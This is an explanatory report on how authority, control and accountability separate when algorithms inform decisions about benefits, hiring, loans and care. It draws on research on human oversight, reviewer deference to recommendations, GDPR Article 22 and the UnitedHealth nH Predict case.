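# Authority, control and accountability in decisions made with algorithms

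## Authority, control and accountability, and how they come apart

Public bodies and companies use algorithms to help decide who receives a benefit, a job interview, a loan or a course of treatment. The algorithm may be a formula with a handful of weighted factors or a model trained on millions of past records. Its output is usually a score, a category or a recommended action, which a person or organisation then turns into a decision. One party may have the legal power to decide, another may do the work that shapes the outcome, and a third may have to answer for it.

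Four roles recur in decisions made with algorithms. The affected person is the person the decision is about. The deploying organisation is the public body or company that uses the system to decide about people, and the vendor is the company that builds or supplies the system. The reviewer is the human who checks or approves the system's output in an individual case and can, at least formally, override it.

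Formal authority is the legal or organisational power to make, approve or reverse a decision. It comes from a statute, a contract or a job description, so anyone can look up who has it. Operational control is the practical ability to change an outcome. It requires information, time, competence and freedom from penalty, and no document can establish who has it. Accountability is the duty to explain and justify a decision to a body that can question it, judge it and impose consequences.

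In practice, the person affected by a decision needs explanation and appeal. An explanation is information that lets them understand why the outcome happened and check whether it was right. An appeal is any procedure in which someone with the power to change the outcome reconsiders it at the affected person's request.

### What accountability requires

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between two parties, which he calls the actor and the forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and judge the answers, and the actor may face consequences. The forum might be a court, a parliament, an auditor or a professional tribunal. People often use the word more loosely, to praise good government, but Bovens wanted a concept narrow enough for researchers to establish whether an official or agency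 is subject to accountability. He wrote about public institutions, but the definition fits companies equally well.

Scholars disagree about whether consequences are essential to accountability, and some consider reporting and debate enough. Bovens argues that the possibility of consequences separates being held to account from just supplying information. He avoids the word "sanctions" because an ombudsman who cannot fine anybody may still be very effective at getting people redress. Later scholarship, such as *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, still divides the accountability relationship into much the same steps.

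This definition excludes much of what is called accountability. A vendor that publishes a technical description of its model has been transparent, but it has not given an account unless a particular body can question the vendor about that description. Control differs from accountability because Bovens takes it to mean having power over someone, which a manager can exercise through orders, budgets or bonuses without anyone having to justify anything.

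An appeal also differs from accountability, although a tribunal can provide both. An appeals officer can quietly reverse a refusal without anyone having to justify the original decision, while an ombudsman who condemns a decision may have no power to change it.

### What control requires

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that a human who supervises an AI system can reduce its risks only if they have causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

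Causal power means that the overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. For a tool that ranks university applicants, it may be enough that the overseer can disregard the ranking and report problems to the provider. A stop button that does not work gives no causal power, and neither does a right to object in a workplace that ignores objections by default. Sterz and colleagues call these "pseudo-options".

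Epistemic access means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what might go wrong, which interventions are available and what each would lead to. The overseer can be unsure about much of this and still know enough to act. Self-control means being able to choose a course of action and follow it through, which exhaustion or monotony can prevent. If watching a fleet of autonomous vehicles is so dull that any normal person's mind wanders, the oversight fails however good the controls are.

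A person has fitting intentions if they want to do the job properly. A racist who oversees an admissions system and overrides its high rankings of applicants of colour meets the other three conditions but not this one.

Operational control corresponds roughly to the first three conditions, while intentions affect whether the reviewer uses it. Competence is not a separate condition because it works through the others. A competent reviewer knows more and uses the available powers better. Time also matters, because a reviewer with a few seconds per case cannot learn enough to disagree, and an override that is available only for a split second is hardly usable.

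Penalties are harder to classify as limits on control. Sterz and colleagues describe overseers who must file a report after every override. Overseers who expect to have no good explanation for overriding may accept an output they would otherwise have changed. Because agreeing with the system requires no report, the duty to explain pushes overseers towards agreeing. Sterz and colleagues treat this as a problem of intentions, and on their account overseers still have the option to override even if it is unattractive. But anyone predicting what overseers will do still has reason to count the penalty as a limit on control.

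People may also supervise a system less carefully because it works well. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation with less scrutiny than the evidence warrants, and Sterz and colleagues note that it is especially likely when the system is reliable. Reviewers then have good reason to attend to other things, until an unusual case arrives. Seeing the output too early can also affect their judgment. For example, a judge who reads a high risk score before forming a view tends to notice the facts that fit the score. One remedy is to show reviewers the output only after they have reached their own conclusion.

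The four conditions are a conceptual proposal. Sterz and colleagues do not specify how much power and knowledge is "sufficient", because a factory robot and an admissions tool call for different amounts. They describe the evidence on human oversight as mixed. Operators found the machine's errors in some studies but overrode accurate outputs in others. For certain classification tasks, accuracy was higher when the system limited the human's choice to a short list that very probably contained the right answer. Giving reviewers more discretion therefore does not always improve decisions, although they need some control to correct anything.

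### Three patterns

A person can have authority, control or accountability without the other two. A supervisor who must approve hundreds of recommendations an hour has authority over all of them but controls almost none. A vendor's engineer who moves a cut-off score changes thousands of outcomes without having authority over any of the cases, and no one may be able to require the engineer to explain the change. A newly appointed director may have to answer to an audit office for a predecessor's decision that nobody can now undo, and so be accountable for something they never had authority or control over.

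In decisions that involve algorithms, three combinations cause most of the trouble.

A reviewer may have authority over a decision but no control over it. For example, a caseworker may sign a refusal after seeing only a recommendation, having no time to open the file, or risking a poor appraisal for departing from the recommendation. Such a reviewer cannot give a real explanation. They can only repeat the output or construct a justification afterwards. Constructing a justification is arguably worse, because the affected person will spend the appeal disputing reasons that played no part in the outcome. On appeal, a second reviewer with the same information, time and targets will probably reach the same result, whereas one who can gather new evidence and disagree without penalty may reach a different one.

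A company that produces a score may strongly influence a decision without being accountable to anyone for the result. Suppose a lender buys credit scores from another company and refuses nearly everyone below a certain score. The lender can tell an applicant that the score was too low, but not why. The scoring company knows why, but can say that it didn't refuse the loan. If the applicant appeals to the lender, the lender can reconsider the loan, but the score stays the same. A complaint to the scoring company might get the data behind the score corrected, but cannot by itself reopen the application. The applicant has to succeed with both the lender and the scoring company, and may have an enforceable right against only one of them.

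An organisation may have to answer for a vendor's model that it cannot inspect. A court can summon the agency that cut somebody's benefit, and the agency accepts that the decision was its own, but the contract or the vendor's claim to trade secrecy prevents it from examining how the model works. The agency has authority and accountability but lacks epistemic access, so it can explain which data went in and what came out, but little about how one led to the other. An appeal can still help the person affected, since the agency is free to set the output aside and decide the case afresh. But the model doesn't change, so the next person with similar circumstances gets the same wrong result and has to appeal as well.

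These patterns can easily occur together. For example, an agency that cannot inspect a model will have trouble giving its reviewers the information they need to contradict the model's output.

### Where the blame goes

Accountability can also fall on the wrong person. A moral crumple zone is a human who takes the blame for a system over which they had little control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) named the effect after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, but here blaming the nearest operator protects the technology's reputation.

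One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 on its way from Brazil to France, killing all 228 people on board. In an Airbus of this type, computers translate the pilot's inputs into movements of the control surfaces, and in normal operation they block any manoeuvre that would stall the aircraft. About an hour and a half into the flight, ice clogged the sensors that measure airspeed. Without a usable reading, the computers handed primary control to the pilots and turned off the stall protection.

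One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up, although recovering from a stall requires pushing it down. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing, and at one point one pushed while the other pulled. The angle of the wings to the oncoming air then became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. The aircraft hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

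French investigators described a combination of causes, including the sensors, how the system gave feedback, and the crew's training and responses. American news reports led with the pilots and mentioned further down that Airbus already knew of the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors, though not yet on this aircraft.

Elish's argument is about how the rules divided the roles beforehand, though she does not claim that the pilots did well and thinks they should have had the knowledge and time to recover. A US regulation makes the pilot in command the "final authority" over the aircraft, however much of the flight the software controls. The certification standard counts an autopilot as working correctly so long as it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. When a disaster arises from the interaction between pilot and autopilot, only the pilot can officially have failed.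 A benefits agency can create the same structure if its vendor promises only "decision support" and a caseworker signs the decision.

The analogy has limits, some of which Elish points out. She writes about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability. She gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose software error led to massive overdoses in the 1980s. Blame went to the machine and its manufacturer. The technicians had no way to see the malfunction, and fault had been assigned after months of inquiry before the public heard of it. She suggests that crumple zones form most easily right after a highly publicised event. Wrongful refusals of benefits or loans tend to come to light slowly, one by one, which makes them more like the Therac-25 than like a plane crash. Caseworkers may therefore escape public blame more often than pilots do, though the cases don't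 show that they escape it inside their own organisations.

Experiments give the idea some support. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues had Americans read about a car that killed a pedestrian. The car had a main driver and a second driver whose job was to step in if the first made an error, and either could be a human or a machine. When only one driver erred, readers blamed that driver, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine shared the car and both erred, the main driver by failing to swerve and the second by failing to intervene, readers blamed the human more.

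On a 100-point scale that combined blame with causal responsibility, the machine scored 68 when machines were both main and second driver. Its score fell to 57.2 when it was the main driver and a human was second, and to 53.4 when those roles were reversed, although its behaviour was identical throughout. In a further study, a fully automated car scored 75.6 on its own, compared with 59.5 and 48.5 when it shared control with a human.

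The size of the effect is much less settled than its direction. In the first two studies, readers blamed the human about 17 points more than the machine when both had erred. The gap was about 11 points when the researchers presented the story as a realistic newspaper article, and 2.6 points in a nationally representative sample of 2,000 people. Those last two studies included no machine-only car, so they did not test again whether a human's presence lowers the machine's blame. All the crashes were hypothetical. Awad and colleagues conjecture that similar patterns would appear with judges and doctors.

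*Don't blame me* (2026) found that, in an experiment that ended in a drone crash, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than those who had one. This fits Sterz and colleagues' view that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible. On their view, a reviewer who lacks these is not responsible for an error, even if the job description assigns them that responsibility.

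Blame falls on the wrong people partly because it is hard to trace who is responsible. Bovens discusses this as the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to what an organisation does that outsiders cannot tell who did what. A forum can hold to account the organisation as a whole, its head, every member, or each individual in proportion to their contribution. Bovens finds the last option the most morally adequate, but it requires knowing what each person did, which outsiders do not. When an agency buys an algorithm, the contributors work for at least two organisations, and the agency's chain of command does not extend to the vendor's programmers.

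### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), gives people the right not to be subject to decisions made by automated processing alone, including profiling, if those decisions have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract between the person and the organisation, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must itself lay down suitable safeguards. Under any of these exceptions, the decision may use especially sensitive data, such as health data,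 only if suitable safeguards are in place and either the person has explicitly consented or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest.

The article remains in force in the EU, while the United Kingdom has replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D of its own version of the regulation, according to Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*. The European Commission has proposed changes to the article as part of a wider simplification of digital law. An early draft from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop those changes, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council agreed its negotiating position on the package in October 2026. Talks could not begin until the European Parliament had also adopted a position, which it had not yet done in late November, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection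 Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026).

Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If a reviewer with authority but no control counts as a human decision-maker, an organisation can avoid the article by hiring somebody to click "approve". Uber drivers have gone to court over what counts as real human involvement. The safeguard of a right to human intervention has a similar weakness, because it protects people only to the extent that the person intervening can change the result.

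### The arithmetic of review

Reviewers can't correct more errors than the number of recommendations they override. Suppose a share *e* of an algorithm's recommendations is wrong, and reviewers override a share *o* of all recommendations, which is the override rate. If *e* is larger than *o*, at least *e* − *o* of all cases stay wrong, even if every override corrects an error. For example, if 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong and reviewers override 20, at least 80 errors remain.

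The real figure is usually higher, because some overrides reverse recommendations that were right. When a decision can only be yes or no, each of these overrides creates a new error. If 10 of the 20 overrides correct a mistake and the other 10 introduce one, 100 of the 1,000 decisions are wrong after review, the same number as before. Reviewers whose overrides are wrong more often than right make the results worse.

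None of this makes a low override rate proof of rubber-stamping. An accurate tool needs few overrides, and the same rate of 2 per cent is compatible with very different situations:

| Wrong recommendations per 1,000 | Overrides | Fewest errors left after review |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 100 | 20 | 80 |
| 300 | 20 | 280 |

The reviewers in the top row may have done a perfect job, while those in the bottom row missed at least 280 errors. The override rate alone isn't enough to tell the two rows apart. A high rate is no more informative, since reviewers could be overriding good recommendations.

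A proper test of reviewers needs cases whose right answer the tester already knows. An organisation could have independent experts decide a random sample of cases without seeing the algorithm's output, then pick out those the algorithm got wrong and mix them into the reviewers' ordinary work. If reviewers correct 15 out of 100 such cases, they catch 15 per cent of the errors, regardless of the tool's overall accuracy. The test also needs cases the algorithm got right, to count how often reviewers spoil a good recommendation. Successful appeals identify some errors without this extra work, but the people who appeal are not a random sample of those the algorithm got wrong, so the share of appeals that succeed is a poor estimate of the error rate.

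## What reviewers do when an algorithm recommends: experiments and field records

Researchers have studied reviewers in experiments, where they can plant biased or mistaken recommendations, and through the records of agencies that use algorithms every day. The results vary widely. In one experiment, people shown strongly biased recommendations chose mostly from the favoured group about 90 per cent of the time. In another, professionals followed even the strongest recommendations only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

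Automation bias leads reviewers to make omission errors, when they miss a problem because the system did not flag it, and commission errors, when they follow a wrong recommendation despite having information that contradicts it. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency. People who have seen a tool make mistakes ignore it even where it is more accurate than they are. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, point out that research on automation bias mostly concerns diagnosis, such as a pilot working out what is wrong with an aircraft. Research on algorithm aversion mostly concerns forecasts, such as how well a student will do. Hiring and lending decisions rely on forecasts, while checking whether somebody qualifies for a benefit is closer to diagnosis, so results from one kind of decision may not apply to another.

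### Recruiters and bankers in Italy and Germany

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service, ran an experiment with 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment.

The researchers first measured how 528 members of the public, who served as the applicants, would turn out as employees and as borrowers. Each person added up sets of four numbers for five minutes, which stood in for job performance. Each also received a loan of 100 units of experimental currency, worth €4.30, which grew to 300, and chose how much to repay.

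Each professional then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, either to hire or to lend to. They saw each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education and income, along with an interview score from a questionnaire on motivation and self-confidence. Recruiters earned money for each arithmetic problem that one of their chosen applicants had solved correctly, and bankers earned what one of their borrowers had repaid.

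Of the professionals, 460 decided alone, 477 had recommendations from a "generic" AI and 474 had recommendations from a "fair" one. The generic AI used all six characteristics and favoured men strongly and Germans less strongly. The fair AI left out gender and nationality. Each AI gave every applicant an overall grade and a grade for each characteristic it used. The researchers told the professionals which AI they had, and warned users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

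Gaudeul and colleagues expected professionals to follow the fair AI more often than the discriminatory one, but found no difference. When one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher than the other's, the largest gap possible, professionals chose the better-graded applicant about 55 per cent of the time. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary, reports that overseers are just as likely to follow an AI whether or not it is fair. This is accurate, but professionals didn't follow either AI very much, and Gaudeul and colleagues describe the result as algorithm aversion. The finding is therefore not evidence that professionals obeyed a discriminatory AI.

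The recommendations still affected who got chosen. Without AI, the professionals somewhat favoured women and Germans. The preference for women disappeared with the fair AI and, according to the conference paper, turned into discrimination against women with the generic AI. The full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), is less clear about gender. It states in one passage that both AIs reduced a bias against men, and in another it reports the reversal among male professionals. Both publications report that the generic AI hurt Italian applicants. The full report adds that this effect was larger among Italian professionals, who had shown no bias against Italians when they decided alone.

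The recommendations led people to discriminate more, even though people mostly ignored them. Suppose a recommendation changes only one choice in 20, but always against the same group. Over thousands of decisions, that group loses out.

The professionals' independence did not improve their choices either. Bankers with the generic AI got back an average of 110 units on each loan of 100, about the same as bankers without AI. They would have got back 120 by always following it. Recruiters with the generic AI hired people who completed 60 sums on average, and always following it would have raised the average to 65. Without AI, the professionals did no better than choosing at random. The gain from following the AI may be overstated, since the researchers trained the models on the same pool of applicants and had no separate test set. Even so, these reviewers were free to override the AI but had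 no good basis for doing so, because they knew only the characteristics on the screen, and the generic AI had used all of them.

The professionals also had little insight into their own behaviour. They rated the generic AI and the fair AI as equally fair, despite the warning, and those who reported relying on the AI were no more likely than the others to follow its recommendations. If a rejected applicant asks a recruiter how much the software mattered, the recruiter may therefore answer honestly but incorrectly.

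Thirteen of the professionals gave hour-long interviews afterwards. They generally saw their job as representing their employer, and did not want to challenge its guidelines even where those conflicted with their own sense of fairness. "A bank is there to make money, not to help people," one banker said. Others accepted a discriminatory recommendation if it fitted their company's strategy. Interviewees wanted clearer guidance on when to override, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions or the AI's had turned out well. Interviews with thirteen volunteers can't show how common these views are, but they suggest that a reviewer who overrides freely in an experiment might not do so at work.

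Several interviewees also thought they could see how an applicant's characteristics combined, while the AI merely added them up. This gave them a poor reason to trust themselves over the models, which could in fact take combinations into account. The separate grades in the explanations came from LIME, a technique that estimates how much each input contributed to a particular output. The researchers concluded that this simplified display had encouraged the mistake.

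### Biased recommendations in résumé screening

An American experiment found much more deference. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, analysed how 528 online participants screened résumés for 16 occupations, ranging from housekeeper to nurse practitioner. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. All four had similar qualifications; the fifth candidate was plainly unqualified. Names and association memberships signalled the candidates' race. Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to choose two people from one racial group and one from the other.

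Participants did the first round without AI, then three more in random order with neutral, moderately biased and severely biased recommendations. The neutral AI recommended one candidate from each group. For the moderate bias, the researchers measured how often real language models preferred white candidates and either copied those rates or reversed them. The severely biased AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other.

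The table gives the estimated percentage of participants who chose mostly white candidates.

| Recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49 | 41 |
| Neutral | 49 | 54 |
| Moderately favoured white candidates | 75 | 70 |
| Severely favoured white candidates | 90 | 85 |
| Moderately favoured non-white candidates | 25 | 23 |
| Severely favoured non-white candidates | 9 | 14 |

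When the AI was moderately biased, participants favoured white candidates at about the same rate as it did, but they slightly resisted severe bias. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) suggests that people may recognise severe bias without being able to cancel it out.

Participants who followed the AI may have acted reasonably. The four qualified candidates were about equally good, and the rules forced participants to prefer one group, so someone with no strong reason to choose either might let the AI break the tie. The experiment therefore shows that a recommendation can settle a close decision, but not that people would accept a clearly worse candidate, because the AI never recommended the unqualified one. Whether participants acted reasonably makes little difference to the rejected candidates. If every close decision goes the same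 way, one group gets fewer interviews even though no reviewer has made an obvious mistake.

The two hiring experiments differed in ways that may explain their results. The Joint Research Centre warned its professionals about the generic AI. Wilson and colleagues told participants that the study was about whether AI recommendations resembled human ones and made decisions more efficient, and revealed its real purpose only at the end. The European professionals could also earn more by choosing well, whereas the American participants got a fixed payment. But neither team varied these conditions among its own participants, so the results don't show which difference mattered.

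Wilson and colleagues also tested whether taking an implicit association test could help. Test takers quickly sort words and pictures related to race and social status, and their reaction times indicate which ones they associate with each other. Employers already use such tests in unconscious bias training. Some participants took the test before screening résumés and others after.

Taking the test first appeared to make choices less stereotyped. For high-status jobs, for example, participants' preference for Black or Hispanic candidates rose by about 13 per cent. The order of the tasks had a statistically significant effect that depended on the job's status, but no individual comparison was significant. There was also no significant evidence that the test changed how participants responded to the AI's recommendations in particular. It may have made them think about race more carefully in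 general, which is useful but different from teaching them to spot a biased tool.

Thinking poorly of the AI did little to protect participants from its influence. Those who considered its recommendations poor were still 44.6 per cent less likely to favour white candidates for high-status jobs when the AI severely favoured the other candidates. This analysis was exploratory, and the résumés were AI-written and all for male candidates. Still, the result adds to the Joint Research Centre's evidence that reviewers cannot reliably tell how much a recommendation influenced them. A recruiter with a low opinion of the software may not mention it when explaining a decision.

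### Does more help make people better at catching errors?

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on questions that a system passed to humans because the AI had the lowest confidence in its answers. It is one of the few 2026 experiments to separate right from wrong recommendations. Of the 122 questions analyzed, the model got 46 right and 76 wrong.

"Top-2 assistance", which showed people the model's output directly, raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points when it was wrong. People adopted the model's wrong answers more than half the time.

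The study treats this as overreliance, but accuracy did not fall on the questions the model got wrong. Weighted by the number of questions, people were about 10 points more accurate on average with the help than without it. However, they did not correct the model's errors, which was the reason for passing them the questions. Another method, "Subtask assistance", left people 25.1 points less accurate than Top-2 where the model was right and made no significant difference where it was wrong. Changing the form of the help therefore lost much of the benefit without clearly making people better at catching errors.

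Explanations have an equally mixed record. In research that De-Arteaga and colleagues review, explanations of Facebook's news feed helped users understand how the system worked but did not help them judge whether its output was correct, which a reviewer needs to do. A loan officer who learns that income counted heavily against an applicant, for example, cannot tell from this that the income figure is out of date.

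### What agencies' records can show

Some public agencies record how often staff depart from an algorithm's recommendation. Polish job-centre clerks rarely changed the category that a profiling system gave to unemployed people. Spanish police mostly kept the risk level assigned by VioGén, a system that assesses the danger of further violence against victims of domestic abuse.

Low override rates like these don't show how the staff reached their decisions, so they are not proof of rubber-stamping. A police officer who investigates thoroughly and agrees with the system leaves the same record as one who accepts its recommendation without checking.

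In the Dutch childcare-benefit scandal, benefit staff received files that a model had scored as high risk, but they were not told why and could not work out the reason from the file. They could not check whether the suspicion had any basis or tell the parent what had caused it, so a parent who appealed would have had to guess what to disprove.

There is some evidence from American courts that reviewers depart from recommendations, though not always for the better. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes research by Stevenson, who found that Kentucky judges adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations but later drifted back toward their earlier practice. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite another Kentucky study, in which judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones, which widened the racial gap in who was jailed before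 trial.

### Child-welfare calls in Allegheny County

The best evidence that reviewers can catch errors comes from a software fault. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline staff decide whether a report of child abuse or neglect needs an investigation. Since August 2016 they have had a risk score from 1 to 20, which a model calculates from official records, including child welfare and criminal justice records. The model estimates the chance that the authorities will remove the child from home or that the hotline will receive another report. If the estimated risk of removal is high enough, the tool marks the call as a "mandatory" investigation, but staff can still decide not to investigate if a supervisor approves.

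For a time, the fault gave the model incorrect information, often zeros in place of other values, so staff saw some wrong scores without knowing it. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with what the staff had done. They left out calls that the law required the county to investigate, since staff had no choice about those.

Staff sent for investigation 66 per cent of all calls that the tool marked mandatory. Of the calls it had marked by mistake, they sent 57 per cent and rejected 43 per cent, even though each rejection needed a supervisor's approval.

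Staff were better at catching scores that were too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60 per cent of calls for investigation if the correct score was higher, compared with about 30 per cent if it was not. When a call should have been marked mandatory, they were about as likely to send it for investigation whatever score they saw, even if the displayed risk of removal was more than 12 points too low.

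The investigations suggest that these were good decisions. Social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated calls with underestimated scores in the 11 to 15 range, but for only 15 per cent of the other investigated calls in that range. These results matter because the recalculated score is only the model's estimate, so a decision that agrees with it could still be wrong.

The staff did take some account of the tool. Before its introduction, they investigated 58 per cent of the calls that would have qualified as mandatory, and afterwards 71 per cent. They also investigated fewer low-risk calls. This is close to how a reviewer should act, using the score when it is informative and departing from it when something else in the case contradicts it.

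De-Arteaga and colleagues think several things helped. Staff had information from the call, and they had the access and time to look up the original records, which still contained the correct information. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, so they knew how to read the records without it. The researchers based this view on the data and discussions with county staff, not on an experiment, so they could not measure how much each factor contributed. They ask whether employees who joined after the tool was introduced would do as well.

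The fault was also unusually easy to catch. An experienced employee may notice that something is wrong when a family's score is low but the record shows several earlier reports. There may be nothing to notice if the record itself is wrong or the model gives too much weight to correct information. The results therefore give good reason to let staff see the underlying records, but not to expect them to catch every kind of error.

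Staff still sent more than half of the mistakenly marked calls for investigation. Some of the families may have needed an investigation for reasons outside the score, but others probably did not. Staff could have told such a family what had worried them in the call or the records, but not why the score was high, because the tool showed only a number. The screener's decision was the main chance to prevent an unnecessary visit, because an appeal could not have undone it afterward.

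### Four ways to lose control

The three largest studies put reviewers in very different positions.

| | Gaudeul and colleagues | Wilson and colleagues | De-Arteaga and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | Recruiters and bankers | Online participants | Trained hotline staff |
| What they had to go on | Six characteristics, all of which the generic AI used | Similar résumés | The call and the original records |
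| Obstacle to departing | None, though following usually paid more | None | Supervisor's approval for calls marked mandatory |
| Result | Followed the strongest recommendations about 55% of the time | Chose mostly from the favoured group up to about 90% of the time | Sent on 57% of calls marked mandatory by mistake |

The percentages measure different things, so comparing them does not show which reviewers were most obedient. The positions are more useful for distinguishing four causes of lost control.

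The strongest evidence that missing information makes reviewers less effective comes from Allegheny County, where staff could see correct information that the model did not have. The recruiters and bankers had no such advantage, and their overrides did not improve the results. The problem was worse in the Dutch files, because staff did not know what they needed to check. However, these comparisons are between different workplaces and tasks. A better test would give some reviewers the original records and others only the score, with the same cases and the same time to decide.

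Evidence on how lack of time affects reviewers is limited. Wilson and colleagues gave everyone four minutes, about a minute for each qualified candidate, to match the pressure of real résumé screening. Since nobody had longer, the experiment cannot show whether more time would have reduced the AI's influence. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite older research suggesting that time pressure and complex tasks may increase overreliance, and they list time among the likely reasons for Allegheny's results. Reviewers can hardly check a record without time to open it, but how much time they need is still unknown.

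A reviewer who has information and time may still defer to the recommendation. The résumé experiment supports this most directly, subject to the doubt about tie-breaking, and in the 2026 experiment people often adopted wrong answers. The Joint Research Centre's professionals and Allegheny's staff are strong evidence that deference is not inevitable. De-Arteaga and colleagues also cite research that links automation bias to people's experience and their confidence in their own decisions, so a new employee may defer to a score that an experienced colleague would question.

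No study here isolates the effect of penalising reviewers who depart from a recommendation. Allegheny County introduced its score together with the rule requiring a supervisor's approval to depart from it, so either could have caused the rise from 58 to 71 per cent. Staff still rejected many mistaken recommendations, which suggests that a modest obstacle does not remove control, at least where a supervisor is willing to listen. The European interviews suggest that pressure can also be less visible, because employees may not want to go against what they believe their employer wants. Targets like those that insurers set for their staff may be harder to resist than the need for one supervisor's approval, because they apply to every case.

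Having to justify decisions can make reviewers less likely to defer to an algorithm. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study in which social accountability reduced automation bias when people expected to answer to others for their decisions. This seems to conflict with the concern of Sterz and colleagues that requiring a report after every override encourages people to agree with the system. The difference may lie in which decisions people have to justify. A reviewer who must defend either choice has reason to examine the evidence whether they agree with the system or override it.

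*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends requiring reviewers to give reasons when they agree with the algorithm as well as when they disagree, and checking a sample of the cases in which they agreed. These are proposals rather than experimental results, and each has a drawback. If an agency requires a written reason in every case without reducing the number of cases, reviewers may paste the same sentence into all of them.

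## UnitedHealth's length-of-stay predictions and the staff who applied them

Case managers at naviHealth, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth Group, reportedly risked their jobs if patients stayed in nursing homes longer than an algorithm had predicted. The experiments on deference included no such penalty. UnitedHealth denies that the algorithm decides what it pays for, and patients and their families have been suing the company over that question since November 2023.

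The patients had Medicare Advantage, a private alternative to traditional Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for Americans aged 65 and over. A Medicare Advantage insurer must cover at least what traditional Medicare covers, but the government pays it a fixed amount per member, so it keeps more money when care is cheaper. In 2022 a stay in a skilled nursing facility, which provides short-term nursing and therapy after a hospital stay, cost traditional Medicare about $14,650 on average, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024). Thirty days of home health visits cost about $1,907. Insurers would have a financial reason to shorten stays even without an algorithm.

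### What nH Predict calculates

The naviHealth tool, nH Predict, compares a patient with similar past patients to estimate how much care the patient will need after a hospital stay. Its output includes an estimated length of stay and a discharge date, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024).

Accounts of the tool's inputs differ. According to The Hospitalist, the lawsuit describes a tool that compares a patient's diagnosis, age and living situation with those of 6 million patients. Optum, the UnitedHealth business that includes naviHealth, mentions the patient's cognition, mobility and ability to perform daily activities. Both accounts may be accurate, but neither explains how the tool weighs these factors.

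A prediction of this kind describes a group of patients. Under Medicare's rules, though, the insurer must consider the individual patient's medical history, the physicians' recommendations and the clinical notes, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025). Suppose similar patients needed 17 days on average, but some needed 10 and others 30. The average would be a good estimate for planning how many beds a nursing home needs, but a bad reason to stop paying for a patient who needs 30 days.

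### From the prediction to the end of payment

Ross and Herman, reporters at the health news site STAT, obtained the records of a nursing home patient named Walter. The algorithm estimated that she would stay 16.6 days. naviHealth referred to this prediction repeatedly when assessing whether she still met the coverage requirements. Two days before payment was denied, a naviHealth medical director cited it again and claimed that Walter had recovered enough to no longer meet Medicare's criteria.

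Walter's insurer was Security Health Plan, not UnitedHealth. It had hired naviHealth to manage nursing home care, and it declined to answer STAT's questions. The insurer owed her the coverage, but naviHealth supplied both the prediction and the doctor who cited it. A prediction is not one of Medicare's criteria, so the stated reason for ending payment was her recovery. The published records don't show whether the doctor reached that view independently or read her notes with the predicted 16.6 days already in mind.

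Only medical directors make coverage decisions at UnitedHealth, according to the company's statement in The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025), so they have the formal authority to depart from the algorithm's prediction. But STAT reported that the company's medical reviewers deferred to the algorithm even when case managers argued that a patient needed a longer stay.

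In 2022 naviHealth told case managers to keep nursing home stays within 3 per cent of the days the algorithm projected, and in 2023 it narrowed the margin to 1 per cent, according to an article in the AI Incident Database about STAT's findings. Those who missed the target faced discipline or dismissal. One former case manager, Lynch, told STAT that the company fired her for missing it and for falling behind on paperwork, so her case does not show whether she would have been fired for missing the target alone.

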